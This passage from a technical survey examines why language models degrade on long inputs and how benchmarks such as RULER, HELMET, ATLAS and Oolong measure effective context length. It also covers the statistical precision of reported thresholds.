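- When the whole haystack consisted of distractor needles, accuracy at 256K was about 40 points lower. The model often returned a value from close to the right place, so it had found the approximate area but not the exact key.
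- When it had to return eight values for different keys, it scored about 15 points lower than when it had to return one. When several values shared one key, it often repeated some of them and left out others.
- In the task of naming the most common words in a list, more than 80% of its output at 128K was a copy of the worked example at the start of the prompt. On short inputs it never did this.
- On question answering, its score approached what it got without any documents, and some of its wrong answers were the same as those it gave without them.

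The last two errors suggest that the model stopped using most of its input and fell back on the opening of the prompt or on what it had learned in training. Mistral-v0.2 did something similar in the common-words task, where it sometimes answered with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but not in the list. The amount of copying depends heavily on the model. LWM and LongAlpaca also copied, but Mixtral copied much less. This kind of analysis describes how a model fails, and any of the causes in this section could still contribute.

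A stronger test keeps the question the same and changes only the surrounding text. Hong, Troynikov and Huber ran this test on 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba in *Context Rot* (2025). All three researchers work at Chroma, whose database picks out relevant passages for a model to read. The company therefore benefits if people believe that models handle long inputs badly, but it published the code for its tests.

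One question in the test was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The researchers wrote eight needles that answered it, some worded much like the question and others quite differently. They measured each needle's similarity to the question with five embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. On short inputs, the better language models could answer with any of the needles. As the input grew, scores fell faster for needles that were less similar to the question. The needle and question stayed the same, so the decline must come from the added text. This supports the finding in *NoLiMa* that models do worse when the question and needle share few words.

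The test with distractors used a needle that was easy to match and added up to four sentences that nearly answered the question. The question asked for the best advice from a college classmate, so one distractor gave the best tip from a college professor and another gave the classmate's *worst* advice. A single distractor lowered scores, and four lowered them further, with a larger effect on longer inputs. When they failed, Claude models more often replied that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

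The haystack's effect was less predictable. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled its sentences than when they left the essays in order, although a stray sentence should be easier to spot in a coherent essay. Needles on the same topic as the haystack were harder to find than off-topic ones in essays, but there was little difference in scientific papers. Hong and colleagues say they do not know what causes any of these results.

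Context Rot also tested models on 306 questions about past chats. All the models scored much lower when given the full chat history, which averaged about 113K tokens, than when given only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. This test is closer to everyday use, but it doesn't separate the causes, because the full history has more distractors, more irrelevant text and longer distances.

Removing irrelevant text still helps models released in 2026. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) split a long input into chunks of about 140 tokens, used the model's own internal calculations to rank them by relevance to the question, and gave only the highest-ranked chunks back to the same model. On *NoLiMa* at 128K tokens, this raised the accuracy of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a set of English question-answering tasks at 256K words, it raised a newer Nemotron model's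 score from 50.0 to 54.7.

As Kinderman and colleagues kept more chunks, accuracy on *NoLiMa* first rose, because the selection was more likely to include the needle, and then fell, which they attribute to distractors. But more chunks also make the input longer, so the test can't separate the effect of distractors from the effect of length. *NoLiMa*'s haystacks also contain few true distractors, since Modarressi and colleagues removed text that might suggest a wrong answer. Much of the gain from selecting chunks on *NoLiMa* probably comes from giving the model less text of any kind.

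### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to measure the effect of length by itself. They took short problems that most models do well on, split each into a question and the evidence containing all the information needed to answer it, and put filler between the evidence and the question. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, programming, and a simple task of adding three of 50 listed variables.

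They first used essays as filler and tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To check that a model could still find the evidence, they asked it in a separate request to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With about 30K tokens of input, Llama did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 knowledge questions, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them was about 24 points lower. On the sums, its accuracy had fallen 59 points by 7K tokens, while its recitation score had fallen only eight.

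This shows that a model can fail on a long input even when it can find the right passage. It doesn't quite show that the model found the passage while solving the problem in the main test, because only the recitation test included instructions to look for the evidence.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Scores still fell, but less than with essays. With 30K blank tokens, Llama lost 48 points on the sums. The commercial models mostly lost much less. GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1 point on the knowledge questions and 7 on mathematics, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. Claude dropped from 82% to 15% on the knowledge questions, but the paper's results for Claude need some caution because its figures for the sums and for programming are identical, probably through a copying error.

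The strictest version blocked all attention to the filler. The model could draw only on the evidence and the question, as in the short version of the problem, but the tokens kept the positions they had with the filler included. These are the resulting scores, in percent.

| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 blocked tokens | 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 97.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
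| Llama, mathematics | 86.1 | 82.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama, knowledge questions | 62.8 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Llama, programming | 57.3 | 35.3 | 7.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 64.5 | 59.7 | 49.4 |
| Mistral, knowledge questions | 53.8 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | 26.3 | 26.9 |

Distractors can't explain these losses, since the model had no other text to draw on. But the experiment doesn't isolate length as a separate cause either, because only the distance between evidence and question changed. That distance is the cause An and colleagues proposed, and Du and colleagues make this connection. However, Llama 3.1 has a 128K window, so its training should have easily covered gaps of 7,500 tokens. One possible reason for the losses is that positions in ordinary training text run without a break, so the model may never have been trained on an empty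 gap.

In another test, they put the blank space before the evidence, so the evidence and the question stayed next to each other however long the input was. With 30K blank tokens, scores still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Distance can't explain this drop, so the likely cause is the blank tokens themselves, which the model's attention still covers. Longer inputs thus seem to hurt in at least two ways, by putting the evidence farther from the question and by adding tokens that compete for attention.

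Hong and colleagues tested models on a task with no irrelevant text, asking them to copy a run of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. All the models became less accurate as the run grew from 25 to 10,000 words. This is weaker evidence about input length, since the models also had to write thousands of words without a mistake.

If a long input hurts a model even when it can find the evidence, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues had models recite the relevant passages and then answer from that recitation alone. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler, Mistral's score on mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o improved by up to 4 points on RULER's harder question-answering task but did not improve on the easier one at 128K. The method works only if the model recites the right passages, and Du and colleagues say the open models often failed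 to do that on RULER.

### Position in the input

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle, so plotting accuracy against position gives a U-shaped curve. According to *Lost in the Middle*, a blog post about the finding, they saw this curve in every model they tested, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude and versions of MPT and LongChat. The drop in the middle tended to get worse as the input grew.

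There are several theories about why models favour the beginning and end of their input. LLM Stats, a website that tracks language models, describes two. One is that models learn to do this from training documents, which often put their most important content in titles, summaries and conclusions. The other comes from a mathematical analysis that Wu, Wang, Jegelka and Jadbabaie published in 2025. In a transformer, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the first tokens influence everything that follows. The analysis proved that stacking many layers with this restriction favours early positions even without training. It didn't explain the better scores at the end of the input, because it predicted that attention would collapse entirely onto the first token.

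The effect seems to have weakened. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they repeated the original set-up and fitted a trend to how the effect changed with newer models. They class a claim as expired if the trend has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, for example from a 20-point drop to a drop of 4 points or less.

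By September 2026, 22 of the 50 claims had expired, including the claim that models have difficulty finding facts in the middle of a long input, and another 17 had weakened. This is the best available evidence that the 2023 finding no longer describes current models in general, and it contradicts the blog post's description of the middle as a partial blind spot for most models in 2026. But Queen and Zou note that a claim can expire even though the effect remains strong in some models. They also used the original study's set-up, which dates from when most windows were far shorter, so their result may not hold for inputs of several hundred thousand tokens.

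Other tests suggest that the middle is no longer a special problem. Hong and colleagues placed their needles at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. In the models that An and colleagues tested, most failures came from the beginning of the input, where the U-shaped curve would predict good results. That pattern fits a problem with distance from the question better than a problem with the middle. In the copying task, by contrast, models were most accurate when the odd word came near the beginning. Any effect of position therefore depends on the model and the task.

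The other causes may also have weakened since researchers tested them. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post on Queen and Zou's results, Turner (2026) points out that slow publication makes findings about models go out of date. Turner's example is an April 2026 paper that drew general conclusions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Du and colleagues also used GPT-4o, along with two open models older than most of those Queen and Zou tested, and Hsieh and colleagues analyzed the errors of a 2023 model. However, Kinderman and colleagues found that at least some small open models from 2026 still get much worse on long inputs.

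## Does a model have one effective length, or one for each task?

Finding one fact, counting hundreds of items and fixing a fault in a large program make different demands on a model. If its scores on these tasks decline at different rates as the context grows, the model has a separate effective length for each task. *HELMET* allows a direct check because it reports scores on seven kinds of task at five lengths from 8K to 128K tokens.

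The table applies *NoLiMa*'s 85% rule to five of those tasks for two models from 2024, with the 8K score as the base.

| Task | GPT-4o, 8K | GPT-4o, 128K | Effective length | Llama3.1-70B, 8K | Llama3.1-70B, 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 100.0 | 99.9 | >128K | 100.0 | 90.7 | >128K |
| Learning from labelled examples | 82.6 | 86.3 | >128K | 71.6 | 81.4 | >128K |
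| Answering from search results | 73.9 | 70.2 | >128K | 74.0 | 56.2 | 64K |
| Answering with citations | 45.4 | 44.3 | >128K | 44.3 | 7.5 | 32K |
| Re-ranking | 86.9 | 50.0 | 16K | 83.5 | 24.5 | 16K |

Llama3.1-70B has an effective length of 16K, 32K, 64K or more than 128K, depending on the task. GPT-4o maintains its performance on four of the tasks but reaches only 16K on re-ranking, in which the model reads a set of passages and lists the ten most relevant to a query. Both models scored 100% on the plain needle test at every length, so that test alone would have given both an effective length above 128K.

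### Decay by ability in ATLAS

Huang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 26 newer models. The table lists ATLAS's eight abilities in order, with three basic, then four applied, and finally the holistic category, which stays at its original lengths.

| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Reproduce one of eight similar replies from a long conversation, such as the second poem on a topic |
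| Aggregation | Count and compare items spread across the input |
| Reasoning | Follow links through a network written out as a list of connections |
| Question answering | Name the passages that hold the evidence for a question |
| In-context learning | Label a new example after reading many labelled ones |
| Code | Answer questions about a software project or repair it |
| Memory | Recall a detail from a long conversation with an assistant |
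| Holistic assessment | Answer questions about long real documents, some of which require comparing several |

To measure decay, they compare the AUC up to 128K with the AUC up to 1M:

> decay = (AUC up to 128K − AUC up to 1M) / AUC up to 128K

GPT-5.2's retrieval AUC falls from 88.21 to 47.31, a decay of 46.4% (40.90 / 88.21). Its average over inputs longer than 128K is about 42.

Retrieval and question answering decayed most, with several models losing more than 40% of their AUC on these tasks and a few losing more than 70%. Code decayed least. Individual models often varied just as much across tasks. GPT-5.2 lost 59.2% on question answering but had an AUC of 97.96 on in-context learning up to 1M tokens. GLM-5, an open Chinese model, lost 80.6% on question answering and nothing on in-context learning.

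GPT-5.2's figures partly reflect its smaller window, since it can't retrieve a passage that ATLAS has cut out. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a million-token window, but its retrieval AUC still fell by 41.5%, from 84.96 to 49.67, while its in-context learning score stayed at 98.32. So inputs that don't fit in the window don't fully explain the difference between tasks.

ATLAS's question-answering task gives credit only if the model lists all the passages it should, so it is largely a second retrieval test, and the two steepest declines may be the same finding. Part of the code test is multiple choice, so correct guesses limit how far a model's score can fall even when it has lost track of the project.

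Huang and colleagues also apply the decay formula to the overall ATLAScore. Decay averages 24.3% across the 26 models and ranges from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7. These figures understate the decline, because the holistic category counts the same in both scores. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 13% on the basic abilities and 12% on the applied abilities, and GLM-4.7 lost 61% and 78%.

### Do basic abilities predict applied ones?

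At 128K, a linear fit on models' basic scores explains 61% of the variance in their applied scores. Measurement error probably explains little of the rest, since the scores have margins of error of about two points and the basic scores range from 32 to 89.

The remaining 39% is enough to move 15 of the 26 models by at least four places between the basic and applied lists. GPT-5.2 is third on basic abilities but twelfth on applied ones, because its averages on code and memory are only 41.41 and 44.65. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 rises from eighteenth to sixth. It scores 35.58 on retrieval but 95.23 on in-context learning.

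These figures measure how well models perform, not how quickly their performance falls as inputs get longer. A model that is poor at code may be just as poor at it on short inputs. The decay figures and the *HELMET* curves are therefore better evidence for separate effective lengths.

There is also some evidence for a general ability to handle long inputs. When Huang and colleagues removed each of the seven length-tested abilities in turn, the ranking of models barely changed (its rank correlation with the full one was always at least 0.96). A single average may be good enough for sorting models roughly, but it is much less useful for a particular task because some abilities are almost unrelated. For example, the rank correlation between retrieval and code is only 0.07.

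### Counting across the whole input

Huang and colleagues found that RULER's aggregation tasks no longer separated the leading models and replaced them with questions from a newer benchmark, *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025). *Oolong* builds its questions from ordinary collections of short texts, such as phone messages, app reviews and news headlines. An input might contain hundreds of messages, each with a date and a user number. The model has to say how many are spam, which user sent the most, or whether spam was more common before a certain date.

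Each message is easy to classify, and Bertsch and colleagues removed any that two weaker models both got wrong. The hard part is covering all of them. For questions with a numerical answer, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so a count off by one scores 75% and a count off by four scores 32%.

The table gives scores in percent, with an effective length calculated as before.

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length |
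|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 | 32K |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 | 32K |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 | 8K |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 8K |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 | 16K |

Bertsch and colleagues then wrote the correct label next to every text, so that the models only had to find and count. This raised the scores of four models by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the loss must therefore come from gathering the items rather than judging them.

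Missing answers account for some of the low scores. At 256K tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its whole output allowance on reasoning in 64% of cases and returned nothing, which counts as zero. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, attempting only 32% of the questions at that length and getting 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, so it scored higher overall even though it was less accurate when it answered.

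Even two tests of aggregation can give the same model very different results. *Oolong* has a synthetic half and a half that uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. The questions about the show cover dice rolls and spells, and their answers come from statistics compiled by fans. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, scores about 13% on the synthetic half at every length but 47.9% on transcripts of 55K tokens. On the synthetic half it tries to label every item and runs out of room, and more than half of its attempts contain no answer.

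### Reasoning effort and longer inputs

A model's settings matter as well as the task. ATLAS uses the synthetic half of *Oolong* as its aggregation test, so the two sets of results for GPT-5.2 should be close. In ATLAS, GPT-5.2 averages 88.00 across retrieval, aggregation and reasoning up to 128K, and scores 88.21 on retrieval. Its aggregation score must therefore be at least 75.8, even if its reasoning score is 100. Averaged over the same lengths, Bertsch and colleagues' scores come to about 37. The most likely reason for the gap is that Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" reasoning effort, while Bertsch and colleagues used the default.

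More reasoning doesn't reliably help on longer inputs, though. Bertsch and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in GPT-5-nano, a small model. High effort was better on short inputs, made little difference beyond 64K tokens and was slightly worse at 256K. They suggest that the model can write out a label for every item only while the window has enough room left.

ATLAS includes three models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised all three models' scores over both ranges, but two of them decayed faster with it. Decay rose from 19.8% to 23.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and from 24.6% to 31.2% for GLM-5, while it fell from 32.4% to 26.8% for Kimi K2.5. Huang and colleagues report that reasoning models decay less as a group, but they describe this as a correlation, and these pairs suggest that other differences between the models explain much of it. If reasoning raises the whole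 curve without flattening it, the effective length will increase under a fixed threshold but may stay the same or even decrease under a relative one.

CL-bench, a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, tests reasoning over unfamiliar material. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 texts containing knowledge that models could not have learned in training, such as the legal system of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks based on them. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every item on a checklist, which averages about 17 items. Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the texts, the solving rate was below 1%.

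Solving rates fell as the input grew, at both high and low reasoning effort. High effort raised GPT-5.1's overall rate only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and on several kinds of task GPT-5.2 improved little or did worse with high effort. The trend with length is harder to interpret than in ATLAS, because longer texts come with different and possibly harder tasks. The paper's length bands also run past 120K tokens, although its dataset summary gives 65K as the longest input. No model would reach a threshold such as RULER's 85.6% at any length, so a fixed threshold can't give an effective length for tasks of this kind.

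### Synthetic tests and real work

Many researchers object that synthetic tests are poor predictors of performance on real work. *HELMET* checked this by ranking 35 models at 128K tokens on each synthetic test and on applied tasks, then comparing the rankings. No synthetic test had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the applied tasks, and the correlation for RULER's overall score was below 0.85 on every applied task.

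A correlation near 0.8 would still be enough to separate a very weak model from a very strong one. But most models score close to either 100% or zero on the original needle test, so it can't distinguish between those that pass. Llama3.1-8B found the needle every time at 128K tokens, but between 8K and 128K its re-ranking score fell from 67.0 to 14.0 and its score for answers with citations fell from 36.3 to 2.9. Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, found the needle only 36.2% of the time at 128K, well below Google's own figures, yet it had the best re-ranking score of the models compared. Synthetic tests with similar distractors predicted applied results better than the original needle test did.

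Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SWAA*, a paper on processing long inputs with less computation, also found RULER's tasks "not diverse enough" and relied mainly on questions about past chats. Bertsch and colleagues criticise RULER for its artificial inputs, such as random repeated words. The disagreement affects how people judge new models. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on a version of ATLAS's retrieval test at 256K tokens, down from 91.9%. That drop matters a great deal for comparing near-identical clauses in a contract, but perhaps very little for summarising a report.

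The counterargument is that only synthetic tasks let a tester change the length and keep everything else the same. In two of its applied tasks, answering questions about novels and film scripts and writing summaries, *HELMET* cuts the document off at the tested length. GPT-4o's score on the questions rose from 41.8 at 8K to 59.3 at 128K, and its score on the summaries rose from 28.3 to 43.2. The scores rose because the model had more of the document to work from, which hides any loss from the extra length.

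Realistic tests can also miss a serious fault. Yu and colleagues changed a small Qwen model so that, while reading the input, each token could attend only to the nearest 8K tokens and the first ten. Its score on a RULER task at 128K fell from 85.6% to 3.2%, but its score on LongBench-v2, which uses real documents, rose from 34.6% to 36.7%. The small model had started less than 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing on LongBench-v2's four-choice questions, so its score had little room to fall.

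Tasks built from real questions can also isolate the effect of length. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) took 200 questions from each of two public datasets, kept a passage containing the answer, and put irrelevant text from the same dataset in front of it. As the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where one passage is enough, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts. By the 85% rule, its effective length is at least 2,048 tokens on SQuAD but only 256 on HotpotQA.

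The study is small, and the inputs are very short. Dhara and Sheth also kept only up to 256 tokens around each answer, which may have removed some of the facts that HotpotQA questions need. That could explain the low starting score, but not the fall in scores as inputs grew, because the same passage was there at every length. The method is sound, and RULER's question-answering tasks and *HELMET*'s questions over search results use much the same idea. It works for any question whose evidence fits in a short passage, but not for summarizing a whole book, which has no irrelevant text to add or remove.

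A tester therefore needs both synthetic tests and tests on real material. Synthetic tests can locate the length at which a model starts to fail and help explain why, but only tests on contracts or code can show whether the same length applies to that material.

### What a report needs to state

Huang and colleagues recommend that public comparisons include the range of lengths tested and the results for each ability behind the overall score. An effective length should also be reported with its threshold, base score, length grid and tokenizer. The GPT-5.2 results show that a report also has to give the reasoning setting and the output limit. It should include how refusals, missing answers and inputs too long for the window were counted, since each of these can lower a score even when the model has misread nothing.

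For Gemini 3 Pro, a usable statement of effective length would be that, on *Oolong*'s synthetic questions at the default reasoning setting, the model keeps at least 85% of its 8K score of 90.9% up to 32K tokens, but not at 64K. Tokens are counted with Llama 2's tokenizer, and missing answers count as wrong. Unlike "effective length: 32K", this lets a reader see that the number applies to counting and comparing items, and that finding a single clause in a contract would need a separate measurement.

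## How precise is a reported effective length?

An effective length is an estimate, even when the report gives the task, threshold and settings used to measure it. For example, GradientAI's extended Llama 3 scored 85.4% at 32K tokens, 0.2 points below RULER's threshold, so a different set of test questions might have raised the effective length that Hsieh and colleagues list for it from 16K to 32K.

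### Sampling error

Another random set of RULER examples would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a score *p* (as a fraction) from *n* independent examples, it is at most:

> standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

RULER has 6,500 examples at each length, so the standard error for GradientAI's model at 32K is at most √(0.854 × 0.146 / 6,500) = 0.0044, or 0.44 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the 85.4% score, runs from 84.5% to 86.3%, and the bar is well inside it. If the model's true score were 85.4%, a repeat with new examples could put it above the bar up to one time in three. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 points either side would take about 120,000 examples, 18 times as many as RULER uses.

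The real error is probably smaller than 0.44 points, because RULER gives partial credit and splits its examples evenly between tasks. For the 13 scores that *Double-P* gives for Llama-3.1-8B at 64K, the standard error of the mean would be 0.29 points if each score came from 500 examples. That is still more than the quarter of a point by which the model misses the bar.

The 85.6% pass mark is also an estimate, since it is Llama2-7B's score at 4K. If it came from the same number of examples, its standard error is up to 0.44 points too. The difference between two such scores then has a standard error of up to √(0.44² + 0.44²) = 0.62 points, about three times the gap between GradientAI's model and the pass mark. This extra error matters for the claim that a model reads 32K tokens as well as Llama2-7B reads 4K, but not if 85.6% is just an agreed pass mark.

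All the models share one bar, so an error in it applies to all of them. If the bar were one point lower, effective length would rise from 16K to 32K for GradientAI's model, from 32K to 64K for Llama3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x22B, and from below 4K to 4K for LongChat. A bar one point higher would change none of the 17 results.

### Examples that share a text or a question

The formula assumes that examples are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. *NoLiMa* has 7,540 examples at each length but only 58 pairs of question and needle. The standard error of a score of 85% would be 0.4 points if all the examples were independent, and 4.7 points if the result depended entirely on the pair. The true figure is in between, so Command R+ could easily have missed the threshold at 1K, by 0.3 points, by chance.

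A related problem arises when a tester samples several answers to each question. Standard errors that account for the repetition can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it, according to work by Miller cited in *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results.

In ATLAS's retrieval test, several questions share one long text, and Huang and colleagues account for this when they calculate the interval. They subtract the average score from each answer's score, add up these differences within each text, and then square the sums. If a model does badly on a whole text, the differences there add up, which widens the interval. Suppose a test has 100 questions, five on each of 20 texts, and the five always succeed or fail together. The test then has only 20 independent results, and the standard error of a score of 85% rises from 3.6 points to about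 8.

Most of ATLAS's length-tested abilities have 100 examples at each length. Even if the questions are independent, a score of 85% on 100 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about seven points either side. With a pass mark of 85% for one ability at one length, only scores below about 78% or above about 92% would clearly fail or pass.

The summary scores are more precise because they combine many examples. Huang and colleagues propagate the error at each length through the AUC and then through the harmonic mean, and they checked the last step with 100,000 simulations per model. The AUC weights lengths unevenly, which limits the gain in precision. Up to 1M, two of the eight lengths have 63% of the weight, so if the errors at all eight are equal, the error of the average is only half that of a single length. The 95% intervals for the final ATLAScores extend about one to two points either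 side.

These intervals are narrow enough to confirm that GPT-5.2's score falls from 73.7 ± 1.6 on contexts up to 128K to 58.2 ± 1.2 on contexts up to 1M, but not to confirm every place in the ranking. Up to 128K, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 77.8 to 77.1, and each score has a margin of error of 1.5 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Claude's lead of 2.0 points up to 1M is about as large as the margin of error for the difference. The models in twelfth to fifteenth place up to 128K are within 0.6 points of one another.

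Since all the models answered the same questions, a tester could compare them more precisely question by question, which removes the variation from differences in question difficulty. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to spend a testing budget for AI search systems, credits Miller with methods for such paired comparisons.

### Too few questions

In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) studied how the number of questions affects conclusions about long inputs. They examined retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for documents and adds them to the model's input. Earlier studies disagreed about how the order and number of documents affect the answers, so the researchers repeated the experiments with recent models.

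The choice of questions was a major source of variation. Small question sets could hide an effect of document order or exaggerate it. To find out how many questions were enough, the researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of several sizes and looked for the size at which the trends stopped changing from one subset to the next. They used sets of that size for the rest of the study. When they re-examined a recent industry study, they linked the discrepancies to choices such as its limited range of questions and its use of language models as judges.

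A tester could check the precision of an effective length by recomputing it on many random subsets of the questions. If half the subsets give 16K and the other half 32K, the test has too few questions to distinguish the two lengths.

Repeating the same questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones. If *Q* is the number of questions and *R* the number of times the model answers each, then:

> variance of the score = (variance between questions) / *Q* + (variance between answers to one question) / (*Q* × *R*)

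Repeating each question more times reduces only the variance from the model answering the same question differently. Asking 50 questions ten times and asking 500 questions once both require 500 answers, but the variance from the choice of questions is ten times as large with 50 questions. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much a model's answers vary.

### Gaps between the tested lengths

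A tester can estimate where a model's score crosses the bar by drawing a straight line between the last score that passes and the first that fails. On a scale where every doubling has the same width, the formula is:

> crossing = *L* × 2^((*S*₁ − bar) / (*S*₁ − *S*₂))

*L* is the last length that passes, *S*₁ is the score there, and *S*₂ is the score at twice that length. For GPT-4, *L* is 64K, *S*₁ is 87.0, and *S*₂ is 81.2. The line reaches the bar of 85.6 when it is (87.0 − 85.6) / (87.0 − 81.2) = 0.24 of the way through the doubling, at 64K × 2^0.24, or about 76K.

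The table applies the formula to five models. The last column shows how far sampling error alone could move the crossing, at the 95% level. It treats the bar as exact and uses the largest standard errors possible with 6,500 independent examples.

| Model | Last pass | First fail | Listed length | Estimated crossing | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.0 at 64K | 81.2 at 128K | 64K | 76K | 70K–82K |
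| Llama3.1-70B | 88.4 at 64K | 66.6 at 128K | 64K | 70K | 68K–72K |
| Llama3.1-8B | 87.4 at 32K | 84.7 at 64K | 32K | 51K | 43K–60K |
| Phi3-medium | 86.8 at 32K | 78.6 at 64K | 32K | 35K | 33K–38K |
| GradientAI's Llama3-70B | 90.8 at 16K | 85.4 at 32K | 16K | 31K | 28K–35K |

GradientAI's model and Phi3-medium have listed lengths of 16K and 32K, but the estimated lengths at which they cross the threshold are only about 4K apart, and the ranges overlap. The six models listed at 32K also differ, with estimated crossings from 35K for Phi3-medium to 58K for Mixtral-8x22B.

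The crossing is more precise for a model whose score drops steeply, although a gentle decline is more useful on long inputs. Llama3.1-70B loses almost 22 points between 64K and 128K, so an error of half a point in its score barely moves the crossing. Llama3.1-8B loses less than three points between 32K and 64K, so the same error moves its crossing by many thousands of tokens.

All of these estimates assume that the score falls by the same amount for each equal fraction of a doubling between the two tested lengths. Hsieh and colleagues found a steady decline in LWM, but only up to the length each version had trained on. An abrupt drop would make the estimate wrong. GPT-4, for example, might have stayed above the bar until 120K and then dropped sharply. Interpolating linearly in tokens instead gives 79K for GPT-4, 72K for Llama3.1-70B and 53K for Llama3.1-8B, so the choice of scale matters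 much less here than the assumption of a steady fall. Only further tests, such as one at 96K, would show where the score crosses the bar.

### Reporting a bracket

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recommends reporting the crossing as a bracket between the last length at which the model passed and the first at which it failed. A model that passes at 8K and fails at 16K crosses the bar somewhere between the two. In Verma's view, a tester shouldn't claim 10K or 12K without testing lengths in between or a good reason to interpolate. If the model never failed, the report should give the longest tested length as a minimum.

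Verma's own experiment used three open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The task was a version of RULER's variable tracking with a chain of six steps. Each model had 30 trials at each length, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The table shows the number of correct trials and how Verma reports the result for a pass mark of 85%.

| Model | 2K | 16K | 28K | Reported result |
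|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 9 | 10 | Crossing between 2K and 16K |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 | 30 | 30 | At least 28K |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 | 30 | 30 | At least 28K |

Verma also tested at 8K but left out that result because two records of it disagreed. Without it, the 8B model's bracket is very wide. Interpolating would give about 3K on a logarithmic scale and 5K on a linear one, so neither estimate is very reliable.

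Thirty trials are enough to judge results as extreme as these. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would get 30 out of 30 less than 1% of the time, and nine out of 30 is far below the bar. Scores near the bar need more trials. On a test of finding the most common words, Qwen3-8B got 27 out of 30 at 28K, but a model with a true accuracy of 85% would do at least that well about a third of the time, so the score doesn't establish a pass. It also doesn't establish the "modest decline" that Verma sees, because the model got 29 out of 30 at 2K, only two more.

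A bracket also needs to allow for sampling error. On RULER, GradientAI's model has a bracket of 16K to 32K, but its score of 85.4% at 32K may count as a failure only because of sampling error. Its first clear failure is at 64K, where it scored 80.9%, so 16K to 64K is a safer bracket.

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) applies five methods for detecting a critical threshold to the same performance data, uses the median as the final estimate, and treats the spread between the methods as a measure of confidence. Changing two of the methods' settings moved the estimate by no more than 0.4%. But all five methods use the same scores, so if an unlucky sample skews those scores, the methods can all give nearly the same wrong threshold.

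### Output limits, prompts and software

The way a tester runs a model can change its score by much more than sampling error. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems, changing only the maximum number of tokens the model could write. At 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of the answers and accuracy was 51.6%. At 1,024 tokens, it cut off 0.2% and accuracy was 93.2%. In a separate run with reasoning turned on and a 256-token limit, the model used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

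These were short problems, but output limits can distort a score–length curve too. If a model writes more reasoning as the input grows, a fixed limit cuts off more answers at longer lengths, and the curve falls even if the model has read everything correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's empty answers on *Oolong* at 256K are an example. Asking for a set amount of reasoning in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to use 256 tokens, it used 433 on average, and when asked for 1,024, it used 735.

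Turning reasoning on also changed scores in ATLAS by more than sampling error. Up to 128K, it raised the ATLAScore by 4.3 points for Kimi K2.5, 7.9 for Qwen3.5 and 14.8 for GLM-5, and each of those scores has a margin of error under two points.

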